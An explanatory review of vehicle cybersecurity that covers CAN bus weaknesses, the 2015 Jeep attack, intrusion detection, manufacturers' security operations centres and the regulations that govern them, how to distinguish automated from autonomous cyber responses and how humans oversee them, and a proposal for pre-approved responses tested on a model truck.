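# Human oversight of automated and autonomous responses to cyberattacks on vehicles

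## How vehicles are attacked, and who responds today

A cyberattack on a vehicle is an attempt to read, alter or disable its computers or the data that pass between them. Cars, vans, trucks and buses now carry dozens of computers and exchange data with phones, servers and other vehicles, so an attacker often doesn't need to touch the vehicle. An automated response is one that engineers fixed in advance and that the vehicle carries out whenever it detects a given kind of attack. An autonomous response is one that the system itself selects or generates when the attack occurs. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) treats this distinction as crucial. Human oversight covers the ways people can approve a response, stop it or examine it afterwards. Oversight matters because the vehicle may be moving when the response takes effect, and isolating a compromised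 computer may also disable a function the driver depends on.

Today, people at the manufacturer still do most of the work of responding to attacks, and their main remedy is a software update. Understanding why this takes so long, and why some engineers want the vehicle to act by itself, requires a rough picture of what is inside a car.

### The computers and their network

An electronic control unit (ECU) is a small computer with a processor, memory and connections to sensors and to the parts it controls. One ECU runs the engine, another the transmission, another the dashboard. A modern vehicle has 70 to 100 ECUs, according to *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025). *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring* (Grimm, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from Karlsruhe, gives a figure of up to 150, which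 includes the newer general-purpose computers.

ECUs depend on each other's data; the dashboard, for example, gets the vehicle's speed from another unit. Most of this traffic runs over the Controller Area Network (CAN), which Bosch released in 1986 to reduce wiring. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, describes how it works. The ECUs share a pair of wires, and every unit receives every message. Each message carries an identifier, which normally belongs to one ECU and also sets the message's priority. If two units start sending at the same time, the message with the lower identifier goes through and the other unit waits. An ECU that produces too many transmission errors disconnects itself so that a defective unit cannot block the rest.

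CAN's design made sense for a closed network, but its messages contain no proof of who sent them. Anyone who controls one computer on the network can send messages under another unit's identifier, crowd out normal traffic with high-priority messages, or provoke errors until a healthy ECU drops off the network. Serag and colleagues think CAN's reputation is somewhat worse than it deserves, since most of its weaknesses would appear on any shared channel and newer vehicle networks inherit them. They also found that, of the papers that propose defences, 88 mainly protect messages against falsification and only five mainly protect the network's availability. Prevention is therefore weakest against attacks that silence a component, and a good response to those attacks would be the most valuable.

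Manufacturers usually divide the vehicle into several networks and join them through a gateway, a computer that can pass or block messages between them. The gateway may, for example, separate the entertainment system from the brakes. Liu and colleagues also show a layout with no gateway, in which the diagnostic socket that mechanics use connects directly to the internal network. Newer designs add fast Ethernet links but keep CAN. According to Grimm, one current Mercedes-Benz architecture has an Ethernet backbone and at least 13 CAN buses.

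Cameras and other sensors supply driver-assistance functions with data about the road. Mobile data, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, keyless entry, the charging socket and the diagnostic socket connect the vehicle to outside systems, including the manufacturer's servers. Some vehicles also exchange messages with each other and with roadside equipment, for instance about their position or an intended manoeuvre. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) lists forged messages of this kind as a threat, along with an attack in which one sender poses as many vehicles.

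### From the entertainment unit to the brakes

In the best-known case, from 2015, security researchers remotely reached the entertainment system of a Jeep Cherokee and interfered with driving functions (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). Liu and colleagues add that the car was travelling at 70 miles per hour and that the researchers, Miller and Valasek, gained control over steering and braking. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Grimm puts the estimated cost at 600 million US dollars.

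An attack of this type generally begins when the attacker finds a flaw in a unit that accepts data from outside. The entertainment unit is a likely target because it has a wireless connection and runs a lot of software. To control the car, the attacker must still get from there into the separate driving network, either through a weakness in the gateway or through another unit connected to both networks. The attacker then imitates the messages that a legitimate ECU would send, and the receiving ECU acts on them because it cannot tell the difference. None of this requires special hardware in the car. Serag and colleagues class this as the weakest kind of access because the attacker is limited to the capabilities of a computer already in the car.

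A response could interrupt this sequence at several points. Cutting the wireless connection may remove the attacker's access, blocking traffic at the gateway may protect the brakes, and ignoring a suspicious message may protect a single function. Each response has drawbacks and depends on the vehicle first detecting something suspicious.

Many attacks now start further from the vehicle. Grimm cites figures from the security company Upstream, which attributed 43% of automotive incidents in 2023 to the servers that communicate with vehicles, 15% to entertainment systems and 1% to the CAN bus as an entry point. Upstream sells monitoring services to carmakers, so its counts deserve some caution, but academic research suggests a similar pattern. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 vulnerabilities in vehicle software found between January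 2022 and September 2024. More than a third lay in external apps and services, nearly three times the share in earlier studies, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Найрозумніші функції вашого автомобіля відкривають двері для хакерів* (2026). Attackers have not necessarily used these vulnerabilities. An attacker who controls a manufacturer's server may reach a whole fleet at once, and a single car is poorly placed to recognise an attack on that scale.

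### What a detector reports

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a vehicle's networks or sensors and reports suspected attacks. Some monitor the traffic on a network, others the behaviour of a single ECU. Liu and colleagues compared 53 systems for CAN. These check for departures from a normal pattern, such as changes in message content, or small differences in timing or electrical signal that suggest the wrong ECU is sending.

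Vehicle security logs usually contain little detail. In *From ECU to VSOC*, Yekta, Loza and colleagues (2025) examine the diagnostic protocol that workshops use to test, reset and reprogram ECUs. They propose that a vehicle should log events such as a diagnostic request that arrives while the car is driving at high speed, or repeated attempts to unlock an ECU without ever supplying the key. The log entry would contain the number of the requested service, a few parameters and the ECU's refusal code. It would not identify who made the request or why, so a mechanic with a badly configured tool might well produce the same entry as an attacker.

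Many such entries also arise in normal operation, so Yekta and colleagues send an alert only after a set number of failed requests within a given time. Some attacks still don't appear in the vehicle's own logs, and in many cases only a comparison with outside information, such as the car's maintenance records, can distinguish an attack from a false alarm. Liu and colleagues found that the detectors they studied concentrate on particular categories of attack and neglect others, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

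An alert also doesn't show how dangerous the situation is. Hamad and Steinhorst give the example of a compromised satellite-positioning receiver, which poses a different level of risk in a car park than on a motorway. They consider detection well researched but describe assessing risk during operation as a young field. This is the more serious gap when choosing a response, because the right reaction depends on what the car is doing at that moment.

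### From alert to software update

Today an alert goes from the car to an office and back. Computing time, storage and connectivity in the vehicle are limited, as Yekta and colleagues point out, so the car cannot record and send everything. Under AUTOSAR, a software standard that much of the industry uses, a component in the vehicle collects the detectors' events and reduces their number. It can, for example, forward only every tenth event, merge similar events into a count, or hold events back until enough have occurred.

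The remainder can travel over the mobile network to a vehicle security operations centre (VSOC), the team and tools that a manufacturer or operator uses to monitor a fleet for attacks and decide how to respond. The analysts there have maintenance records, reports about known attackers, and events from other vehicles of the same model, none of which the car has. Grimm describes how the work is usually divided. Tier 1 analysts check whether an alert is relevant, discard false alarms and assign a priority. Tier 2 analysts work out which systems the attack affects and design a response. They pass cases that they cannot solve, or cannot solve quickly enough, to the most experienced staff in Tier 3, who otherwise search for unknown weaknesses.

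The staff then determine whether the event points to a weakness, whether an attacker could exploit it and how large the risk is, and the manufacturer chooses countermeasures or accepts the risk. If the countermeasure is an update, engineers have to write it, test it and make sure that it works across the many variants of the model sold. Delivering the update over the air is much faster than recalling vehicles to a workshop, but owners can postpone or refuse it.

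Some cases start with information from outside the vehicle. In a 2024 industry survey that Grimm reports, manufacturers relied mainly on public vulnerability databases and their suppliers, and the use of data from vehicles was growing only slowly. The full path from on-board alert to update is a fair description of how the system should work, but many companies probably fall short of it.

Two documents shape this path. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, sets out how to handle cybersecurity from a vehicle's first concept to the end of its life. Its central part is a risk assessment in which engineers list possible attacks, rate how easy each would be and how much harm it would do, and combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. UN Regulation 155 is law in the countries that apply it. It makes type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model, depend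 on a certified system for managing cyber risk, and it requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, detect attacks and respond to them. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely onto the standard's. When a threat calls for a response, manufacturers must mitigate it "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation does not say how long that is.

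### Days, weeks or months

Hamad and Steinhorst doubt that a vehicle security operations center (VSOC) can protect vehicles in near real time, and give three reasons. The VSOC needs a stable connection to the vehicle, but a moving vehicle may lose it and the attack itself may cut it. A large fleet sends so much data that processing it takes considerable time and resources. Handling an incident "might sometimes extend to days or weeks", even when the compromised component is critical. They conclude that each vehicle needs its own autonomous response to supplement the VSOC, not replace it.

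The third reason is cautiously worded and rests on a single reference. Newer work is no more encouraging. Grimm's 2026 dissertation states that developing an update may take months. It also describes an earlier proposal by other researchers for three speeds of response: minutes to switch vehicles into a prepared fallback state, days to reconfigure or isolate the affected components, and weeks to develop an update. These are estimates and targets, not measurements from a fleet. The figure of minutes also assumes that a VSOC can send commands to vehicles on the road, but Grimm's review of the field found that sending reactions back to the vehicle "is not established".

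Part of the delay comes from the standard itself, ISO/SAE 21434. Under guidelines for ordinary computer networks, staff contain an attack first and look for the underlying flaw afterwards. As Grimm reads it, ISO/SAE 21434 covers incident handling only through vulnerability management, and provides for little besides an update or a configuration change that must meet the requirements of a full development process. Grimm concludes that the standard does not ensure a fast enough response.

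Weeks may be a reasonable time to repair a flaw in a million cars, but even minutes are usually too slow to stop an attack in progress, because a car at 70 miles per hour covers about 31 metres every second. The case for a response inside the vehicle depends on the need to stop attacks in progress, so a faster update process would do little to weaken it.

### Who drives and what responds

Autonomous response to cyberattacks is different from autonomous driving, though the two are easily confused. The standard SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. Levels 1 and 2 cover common assistance such as cruise control and lane keeping, with the driver still responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the system drives by itself under specified conditions, and the person may attend to other things. At Level 5, it drives in all situations.

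When an automated driving system can no longer continue safely, it needs to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable and usually stopped state. It might do this by slowing down and pulling over, for example. Engineers developed the idea for failures and for situations outside the system's design limits, such as weather it cannot handle. It is also an obvious candidate for responding to a cyberattack.

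None of this determines how the vehicle chooses that response. A driverless taxi might follow a single rule, under which a certain alert always makes it cut its mobile connection and stop. Its driving is autonomous, but its cyber response is only automated. A car driven by a person might run software that compares several countermeasures, considers the speed and the road, and picks one. That response is autonomous even though a human is driving. The driver is not supervising it, because the driver does not see the messages on the CAN bus or the options the software chose from.

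## What makes a response automated or autonomous

In a footnote, Hamad and Steinhorst define an automated response as one that is "pre-programmed" and follows every detection, and an autonomous response as one "generated and decided by the system independently". These definitions settle easy cases, such as the driverless taxi that always cuts its connection and stops, but not many real designs, because the footnote leaves open what the system has to be independent of. It could be a person who would otherwise approve the response or the engineers who would otherwise have fixed it in advance, and a design may be independent of one but not the other.

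Usage is no more settled elsewhere. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, notes that people sometimes use the key terms interchangeably. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, collects official definitions that contradict each other. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goal or field of use without outside control. An expert forum of the German academy acatech required only that the system reach a given goal, adapting to the situation without human control or detailed programming. Software that chooses how to defend a car might be autonomous by acatech's definition but not by ISO's, because it can't switch to a goal other than defending the car.

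### Six levels and the veto rule

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) takes the distinction between automated and autonomous systems from robotics. A robot that repeats the same weld thousands of times is automated, whereas an autonomous system has to reason about uncertainty and adapt its actions in situations its designers did not program for. Mayoral-Vilches, of the company Alias Robotics, writes mainly about penetration testing, in which people or software attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, so the paper's scale of autonomy fits a car's defences only loosely.

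Mayoral-Vilches describes six levels, from fully manual work to full autonomy. At Level 0 a person works without any tools, which he considers practically impossible. At Level 1 the person uses tools but makes every decision. At Level 2 a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and code, suggests plans for the person to carry out. Level 3 software can complete whole attack sequences in well-defined scenarios but needs people to handle unusual cases and choose countermeasures. Level 4 software also handles countermeasures, with a human supervisor. Level 5 software does everything in all conditions without human intervention, and Mayoral-Vilches knew of no such system in June 2025. Levels 4 and 5 cover the same four tasks (planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating) and differ only in the range of conditions and the human role.

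Mayoral-Vilches applies a strict standard, under which a system cannot be Level 5 if a person can veto any of its actions, because that person is then part of the decision. A system that needs a person's click to proceed reaches Level 3 at most. Even reviewing the system's work afterward counts as having a human in the loop. The main example is XBOW, an AI penetration tester that its makers advertised as needing no human input, although their security team checked its reports before submitting them. Buyers who believe such advertising may cut back supervision just when they need it. The worry is reasonable, but Mayoral-Vilches helped develop CAI, a competitor to XBOW, and describes it as aiming for Level 4.

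The veto rule makes sense as a warning about marketing but works less well as a definition. Adding a cancel button to a system removes it from Level 5 without changing how it chooses a response. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the driving levels from which Mayoral-Vilches adapted the scale, a highly automated vehicle keeps its level even if passengers can pull an emergency stop lever or users can ask to take over the driving. A Level 4 system also doesn't become Level 2 when a test driver supervises it, because the level is based on what the manufacturer designed the system to do.

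UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, so somebody will nearly always review what the car did. If the veto rule disqualifies a response because of that review, it would also prevent any regulated car from reaching Level 5, the top level, however sophisticated its software.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" altogether. In robotics it once meant the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but people gradually began using it for the whole system, and it came to mean the same as "automated". The word also makes it unclear whether a vehicle depends on outside help, which matters for a car that waits for a command from its manufacturer.

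### What the two words run together

*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) bases the distinction on adaptive behaviour, independent problem-solving and the level of human intervention, all at once. That would be harmless if these always rose and fell together. They don't, and for a vehicle's cyber response at least five questions can have separate answers:

- Did the detector learn from data what an attack looks like, or did engineers write the criteria?
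- Did engineers fix the list of possible responses, or can the system produce new ones?
- Who or what selects the response: a rule that engineers wrote for that kind of attack, a person at the time, or software that compares the options?
- Does the method of selection change while the vehicle is in use?
- Can a person approve the response beforehand or stop it?

Machine learning in the detector doesn't make the response autonomous, because the detector only supplies the alert. A response drawn from a closed list can still be autonomous, because software may choose among the options. *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024), for instance, proposes software that picks from a list of 33 responses and adjusts the values behind its choice according to the results. A system that compares options by a method that never changes, and so learns nothing on the road, would still be autonomous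 under Hamad and Steinhorst's definition, at least if selecting a response is enough.

The question about approving or stopping a response concerns the authority that people keep over the software, while the other four concern the software's design.

### The human role as a separate axis

A human in the loop must approve a response before the system carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds without approval unless the person stops it. With later review, people examine the response only after it has taken effect. Each arrangement can apply to a fixed response or to one that the system selects.

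| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed in advance** | A certain alert always leads to a proposal to cut the mobile connection, and an analyst must confirm it. | The car announces that it will cut the connection in ten seconds, and an operator can cancel. | The gateway blocks a forged message at once, and analysts read the log the next day. |
| **Selected or generated by the system** | Software compares several countermeasures, and an analyst must approve the one it ranks highest. | Software chooses a speed limit and applies it, and a person can override it. | Software chooses to isolate a computer and does so, and analysts examine the choice afterwards. |

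Some researchers put everything on a single scale instead. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, define human involvement H as whatever autonomy A leaves over, so that H = 1 − A. They calculate autonomy as

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

where C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. With both weights at 0.5, a simple and safe task (C and R at 0.1) and high trust (0.9) give an autonomy of 0.99. A complex and risky task (0.9 each) with trust at 0.2 gives 0.28.

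Nothing in the formula depends on how the system arrives at its response. Mohsin and colleagues therefore rate the blocking of a known malicious internet address at 0.8 to 1.0, near the top of the scale, even though the system only looks the address up in a list, which is about as pre-programmed as a response can be. The formula makes better sense as advice on which tasks to hand over first. Simple, low-risk work with a trusted tool is a good place to start, but a list lookup is still pre-programmed after it has been handed over.

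BSI (2024), the British standards body, similarly treats autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control in a draft vocabulary for aviation. But in the same vocabulary, BSI's *human out of the loop* (2024) concerns an "automatic system" with authority to act without human oversight. Everyday devices also fit that entry, including bidt's examples of airbags and fire alarms, which have long acted without human control but which hardly anyone would call autonomous.

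*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) describes a method for computing the best moment to act during an intrusion. The same calculation could determine when a security system triggers an automated response or when it alerts a human operator, who then decides whether to act.

The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" don't reliably indicate what people can do. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called RAIL, whose software corrects the steering or speed without waiting for anyone. A person can override it, so the human is on the loop, although the title uses "human-in-the-loop". Mohsin and colleagues use both terms for the same autonomy level.

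An override also has to be usable. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal for governing automated defence in security operations centres, accepts a dashboard as oversight only if a qualified person can understand the action and override it within a set time. By that standard, a stop button that nobody can press in time only allows review after the action. The proposal also treats actions that people can quickly reverse as a separate class, which is sensible, but a reversal comes after the response has already taken effect. An operator can reconnect an entertainment unit ten minutes later but cannot undo an emergency stop in the fast lane.

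### Hard cases

Suppose a detector trained on recorded CAN traffic can trigger only one action, closing the gateway between the entertainment system and the driving network. This response is automated under both definitions, because engineers fixed it in advance and it doesn't adapt to the situation. Only the detection uses machine learning, and Mayoral-Vilches doesn't count mere pattern matching as autonomy. Still, the label makes the response sound a little more predictable than it is. Engineers know precisely what the car will do, but they can't say precisely when it will do it, because nobody wrote down the exact conditions under which the gateway closes.

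An optimiser, which scores the available options and picks the best, is harder to classify when it works from a closed list. REACT, for example, chooses a response but doesn't generate one, so a strict reading of "generated and decided" would exclude it from the autonomous category. But it isn't pre-programmed in the ordinary sense, because the same attack can lead to different responses at different speeds. Hamad and colleagues use both terms, calling REACT autonomous in their paper's title and placing it among "fully automated" systems in the text. The best fix is to require only that a system select or generate its response, which makes the optimiser autonomous.

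Under Mayoral-Vilches's definition, whether REACT is autonomous depends on what counts as an unforeseen situation. REACT groups attacks by their result, such as a component becoming unavailable, so it can respond even to new kinds of attack. A fixed rule that enters a safe mode whenever a component becomes unavailable would show the same apparent adaptation, yet it would plainly be automation. REACT's optimiser also weighs circumstances, but it does so with a formula that engineers wrote. Since Mayoral-Vilches also requires reasoning about uncertainty, REACT probably counts as automated here, so its classification differs between the two definitions.

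Chance also makes responses harder to classify. Because an attacker can exploit a predictable response, a designer might write a rule that, after a certain alert, either blocks the sender or restarts it, with equal odds. Under Hamad and Steinhorst's definition, this rule is best seen as automated, because engineers chose both options and the odds, and the system only picks between them at random. The rule doesn't fit Mayoral-Vilches's description of automation as deterministic and predictable, but it cannot be autonomous either, because it doesn't adapt to anything. Randomness doesn't guarantee varied responses. When Hamad and colleagues randomly varied REACT's weights by up to 20%, the system kept choosing the same response in one of their two test scenarios, because no alternative scored nearly as well.

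A firewall lets data through or blocks it according to rules. If a language model writes a new rule during an attack and puts it into force, the response is autonomous even on the strictest reading of Hamad and Steinhorst, because the system both generated it and decided on it. It is probably also autonomous for Mayoral-Vilches, if the model works out a rule for a situation nobody programmed. On the six-level scale, the system would come close to Level 4 if a person supervised it. *Self-Healing by design* (2026), a proposal for systems that recover from attacks by themselves, likewise allows changes to pre-defined rule sets only at its highest level of autonomy.

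If an engineer has to approve the new rule first, the classifications differ. Under Mayoral-Vilches's levels, the response is Level 3 at most. The footnote definition doesn't clearly classify it, because the system generated the response but didn't decide on it independently. Treating approval as a separate question avoids this problem, because the response can then be described as generated by the language model with a human in the loop.

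The firewall case also shows that a closed list may leave a system more choice than it appears to. "Modify firewall" is one of REACT's 33 responses. If engineers have stored one modification under that entry, the system can only decide whether to apply it. If a language model fills in the details, the entry covers a vast number of actions, including some that would block messages the brakes need. A manufacturer's assurance that its software "only chooses from an approved list" therefore means little until one knows how precisely the entries describe the actions.

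In the last case, an analyst remotely activates a response stored in the car. This fits neither half of Hamad and Steinhorst's definition. The response is pre-programmed, but it doesn't run every time the car detects an attack, and a person, not the system, decides to use it. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, it resembles Level 1, where tools carry out commands and a person makes every decision. In the table, it belongs with fixed responses and a human in the loop, although the analyst starts the response instead of confirming a proposal.

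A stored response becomes autonomous if software at the operations centre, rather than a person, selects it and sends the command. The car receives the same command and does the same thing in both cases, so classifying a response requires examining the operations centre as well as the car.

### Whether a reviewer could have foreseen it

Another test is whether the response was predictable. According to the bidt glossary, engineers cannot explicitly program an autonomous system for every situation it may meet, so even its developers cannot always predict what it will do. One might therefore call a response autonomous if a competent reviewer could not have foreseen it before release. This test has practical appeal because what people could have known beforehand seems to matter more than the type of software, both for approving vehicles and for assigning negligence. An approval authority must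 judge a vehicle before anyone buys it. When a learning system does something unexpected, bidt places any negligence in the decision to sell it without adequate reason to think it dependable, not in the programming.

The test is ambiguous, though, because it could require a reviewer to foresee only which actions are possible, or also when each will occur. Under the first reading, the reviewer can foresee the learned detector's single action, the optimiser's options (if the list describes them precisely), both outcomes of the random rule and the analyst's stored response. Only the language model can produce an action that nobody has examined. Under the second reading, almost everything becomes autonomous, because the reviewer cannot list every occasion on which the learned detector will close the gateway or predict the random rule's outcome. Neither reading is a good replacement for asking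 who selects the response, since the first counts an optimiser as automated and the second counts a single fixed action as autonomous.

A large set of rules can also make a car's responses hard to foresee. A table that fixes a response for each combination of twenty kinds of alert, four speed ranges and ten components that may each be working or not has 81,920 rows. Nobody is likely to read them all, so a reviewer who wants to know what the car will do in a given situation has to look up the row, much as they would have to run an optimiser. If an optimiser's weights never change and its inputs fall into the same categories, engineers can run it on every combination and store the answers as a table. The car would behave exactly as before, so it would be strange to say that storing the answers this way had made its responses foreseeable.

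Engineers would probably generate a table of this size with software, so it is doubtful that a person considered each row and had a reason for it. But reviewers don't need to predict every response as long as they know what the system cannot do. Kang and colleagues propose a security operational design domain, a written limit on what a system may do by itself, defined as a set of permitted combinations of defensive action, asset, time and level of data sensitivity. In their example, software defending an office network may isolate test machines but may not revoke everyone's credentials. A carmaker might let software switch off Wi-Fi at any time but restart the brake controller only when the car is stationary.

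A reviewer can then examine the most harmful action that the limit allows in each condition, without predicting which action the system will choose. This works for both a rule table and an optimiser. It could also work for a language model, if a separate program rejected any firewall rule outside the limit.

However, whoever writes the limit has to anticipate the right situations. Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which defensive software detects files being renamed in bulk, classifies this as ransomware and isolates an important server. Staff were actually carrying out an approved migration. Any reviewer could have foreseen that the software might isolate a server, but nobody had considered the migration when the limit was written. Kang and colleagues also allow exceptions in which strong signs of ransomware temporarily permit actions that the limit otherwise forbids. A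 reviewer would have to examine these exceptions just as carefully, since they apply when the stakes are highest.

With such a limit, every response must be foreseeable, so foreseeability no longer separates automated responses from autonomous ones. A stored rule table still differs from some optimisers because it stays as it was when the reviewer examined it, unless someone updates it. REACT lowers the benefit it assigns to a response that has failed, and RAIL adjusts how it selects responses with experience, so a list of their choices drawn up before release could soon be out of date. For a reviewer, an optimiser with fixed weights is therefore more like a rule table than like an optimiser that keeps learning.

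## Responses fixed in advance

The simplest kind of fixed response is one row in a table. *Intrusion Response Systems* (Foo, Glause and colleagues, 2008) describes network defences in which an administrator lists every alert that might occur and an expert writes a response next to each one. Antivirus software that blocks access to an infected file works like this. For a vehicle, engineers also need to specify in each row when the response may start, when it ends and how the vehicle gets back to normal.

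### The parts of a rule

The trigger is usually an alert from the intrusion detection system. In the scheme Hamad and colleagues use for REACT, the alert contains the attack's source, target and result, such as a component becoming unavailable. The action then starts only if a precondition is true. The rule also specifies where the action applies. For example, if the entertainment unit is flooding the gateway with traffic, the vehicle could restart either of them, but restarting the gateway would probably interrupt the flood for only a moment.

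The action ends when a stop condition is met, which can be a set time or a sign that the vehicle's security rules hold again, though some measures stay in place permanently. A timer is easy to test, but it ends the response even if the attack is still going on. Waiting for a sign of recovery avoids this problem, but a faulty detector could keep the response running indefinitely. Returning to normal may take further steps. Unblocking a connection is instant, but a restarted ECU has to load its software and catch up with the other units' data.

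Ordinary software has long had rules of this kind. Foo and colleagues describe GAA-API, a program that controls access to applications such as web servers. Its rules set conditions for granting access, conditions that must hold during access, and steps to take afterwards. On one web server, it added 30% overhead to a function call, or 80% if it also emailed the administrator. Emailing the administrator therefore added more overhead than checking the rules, at least on the computers of the time.

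### Three rules of rising severity

The table shows one plausible way to write three rules for a car.

| | Discard an expired message | Cut the internet connection | Stop the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The message is older than 50 milliseconds. | A detector reports that an unknown server is controlling a computer in the car. | A detector reports forged steering or braking messages. |
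| **Condition** | The receiver's clock is synchronised. | No emergency call is in progress. | The brakes and steering still work, and there is a safe place to stop. |
| **Action** | The receiver ignores the message. | The firewall blocks the public internet. | The car slows down and pulls over. |
| **Stop condition** | None, because the receiver checks each message separately. | Thirty minutes pass, or an analyst lifts the block. | The car is stationary. |
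| **Return to normal** | Nothing needs undoing. | The firewall restores its earlier settings. | Somebody checks the car before it drives on. |

Discarding one message is a mild response, since many vehicle messages repeat at regular intervals and another will arrive shortly. A standard CAN message has no timestamp field, so a rule that checks timestamps is better suited to Ethernet traffic and messages between vehicles. It works only if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. Hamad and Steinhorst point out that an attacker can disturb the clocks by delaying the messages that synchronise them, without changing their contents.

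Vehicles and factories often synchronise their clocks with the Precision Time Protocol, which exchanges messages in both directions and relies on the two directions taking equally long. If an attacker delays one direction by 120 milliseconds, the receiver's clock ends up wrong by half that, 60 milliseconds. The rule that discards messages more than 50 milliseconds old would then produce the wrong result even when it works as engineers wrote it. A receiver whose clock is 60 milliseconds fast would discard every message, however fresh, and one whose clock is 60 milliseconds slow would accept messages up to 110 milliseconds old.

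Cutting the internet connection helps only if the attacker needs it. An attacker who sends commands from a server loses control, but malicious code that needs no further instructions keeps running. The cut also doesn't stop an attacker connected by Bluetooth or through the diagnostic socket. The rule also works only if the car can manage without the connection. If the cut includes the link to the VSOC, analysts lose sight of the vehicle and can't lift the block remotely. Grimm lists separate actions for blocking the public internet, the manufacturer's servers for customer features, its update servers, and the whole mobile connection.

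Stopping the vehicle is sensible only if standing still is safer than driving on. This is probably true on an empty residential street, but not on a level crossing or in a motorway tunnel. The car also needs its brakes and steering to stop, and these may be under attack. A milder alternative is limp mode, in which a faulty vehicle keeps driving with reduced performance. Engineers can check clocks and connections before the car goes on sale, but they can't check in advance whether a stop will be safe, because that depends on where the car is at the time.

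### Approved before sale, activated by a person

Changes to safety-critical functions need new approval, so Grimm proposes that the authority approve a set of responses during development. The vehicle would store them, and an analyst at the VSOC would decide when to activate them over the air.

Several parts of the idea of fixing responses in advance already existed. According to Grimm's survey, proposals from 2008 focused on warning the driver through lights, sounds or vibration. Mercedes later suggested blocking individual services first and investigating afterwards. AUTOSAR's firewall specification lets a vehicle switch stored rules on and off while running, and apply some only when parked. In an experimental vehicle network, a detector triggered a block on malicious traffic within 328 milliseconds without human involvement. In related work, services were running again on another computer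 within 1.7 seconds of an order from the operations centre, not counting the time an analyst needs to decide.

#### Choosing what to approve

Grimm started from measures in two guides for ordinary computer networks and removed those that would not work in a vehicle. For example, network staff may redirect an attacker into an isolated system to watch what happens, but a car lacks the spare computing resources to do this. Deleting particular malware or restoring particular files is also unsuitable, because engineers can't specify in advance what the vehicle would have to overwrite. The final list has 32 actions in four categories.

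| Category | Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Containment** | Limit the attack's effects | 18 | Cut a connection, shut down an ECU, enter limp mode |
| **Eradication** | Remove what the attacker has installed or changed | 7 | Restart an ECU, reinstall its software |
| **Observation** | Collect more information | 4 | Send more log data, make detectors more sensitive |
| **Recovery** | Restore full, secure operation | 3 | Install an update, issue new certificates |

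An action can be approved in advance only if it switches a component between settings that engineers have already built and tested. A firewall is well suited to this, and Grimm lists it as a possible way to carry out ten of the 18 containment actions. Eradication is harder because it involves deleting information, although restarting a simple ECU ends an active attack unless the attacker has altered the ECU's stored program. Updates still need new approval, as do changes that harden the vehicle against a repeat attack.

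Grimm proposes to specify, test and approve both the activation and the execution of each response during development. How an authority would do this remains uncertain. Grimm acknowledges that security measures that change during operation may conflict with the strict, static requirements for safety-critical systems. The dissertation's experiments could not test whether the scheme would get responses approved.

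#### From the analyst to the vehicle

The analyst chooses actions based on the damage and how the attacker got in. If the attack came through the manufacturer's servers, for example, the analyst might cut the connection to them. The analyst combines the chosen actions into a "course of action" and selects the vehicles that should receive it. Different vehicle models accept the same command format, so the VSOC can respond across a fleet in parallel, but a mistaken choice would affect just as many vehicles. Grimm leaves better support for this decision to future work and suggests testing responses virtually before sending them.

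Two layers protect the command on its way to the vehicle. A virtual private network limits access to computers on the VSOC's network. Inside it, the vehicle and the VSOC's software prove their identities to each other with certificates and encrypt the command using TLS, the protocol that also protects websites. Each vehicle has its own certificate. The response controller, which receives the command, also encrypts and authenticates the instructions it passes on within the vehicle.

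Every action in the command has a type, a start time, an end time and, where necessary, a target such as a particular ECU. The response controller reports any action that the vehicle model doesn't support. It then works out which settings to change, since one model may connect to the mobile network through a dedicated unit and another through the entertainment system. At the start time it changes the settings and reports whether this worked, and at the end time it changes them back. Because the times are stored, a response stays in force after the vehicle restarts, and a vehicle that has cut all outside contact eventually reconnects.

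The command has no field for speed or any other driving condition. One of the listed actions, "Full shutdown", would start at the set time whatever the vehicle was doing, unless engineers had built a check into the vehicle. Analysts receive data on the vehicle's movement and surroundings, but the data describe the situation before the command, and the vehicle may be somewhere quite different when the action starts.

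### The trial on a model truck

Grimm tested part of the design on a 1:14 scale model of a Mercedes-Benz truck, alongside two simulated vehicles. The truck had adaptive headlights, which dim the high beam for oncoming traffic. It ran a version of a communication program with a real flaw that the developers had since fixed. In the staged attack, an intruder took control of dashboard software and sent a message that crashed the headlight controller. The headlights then stayed as they were, so if the high beam was on, it would have kept dazzling other drivers.

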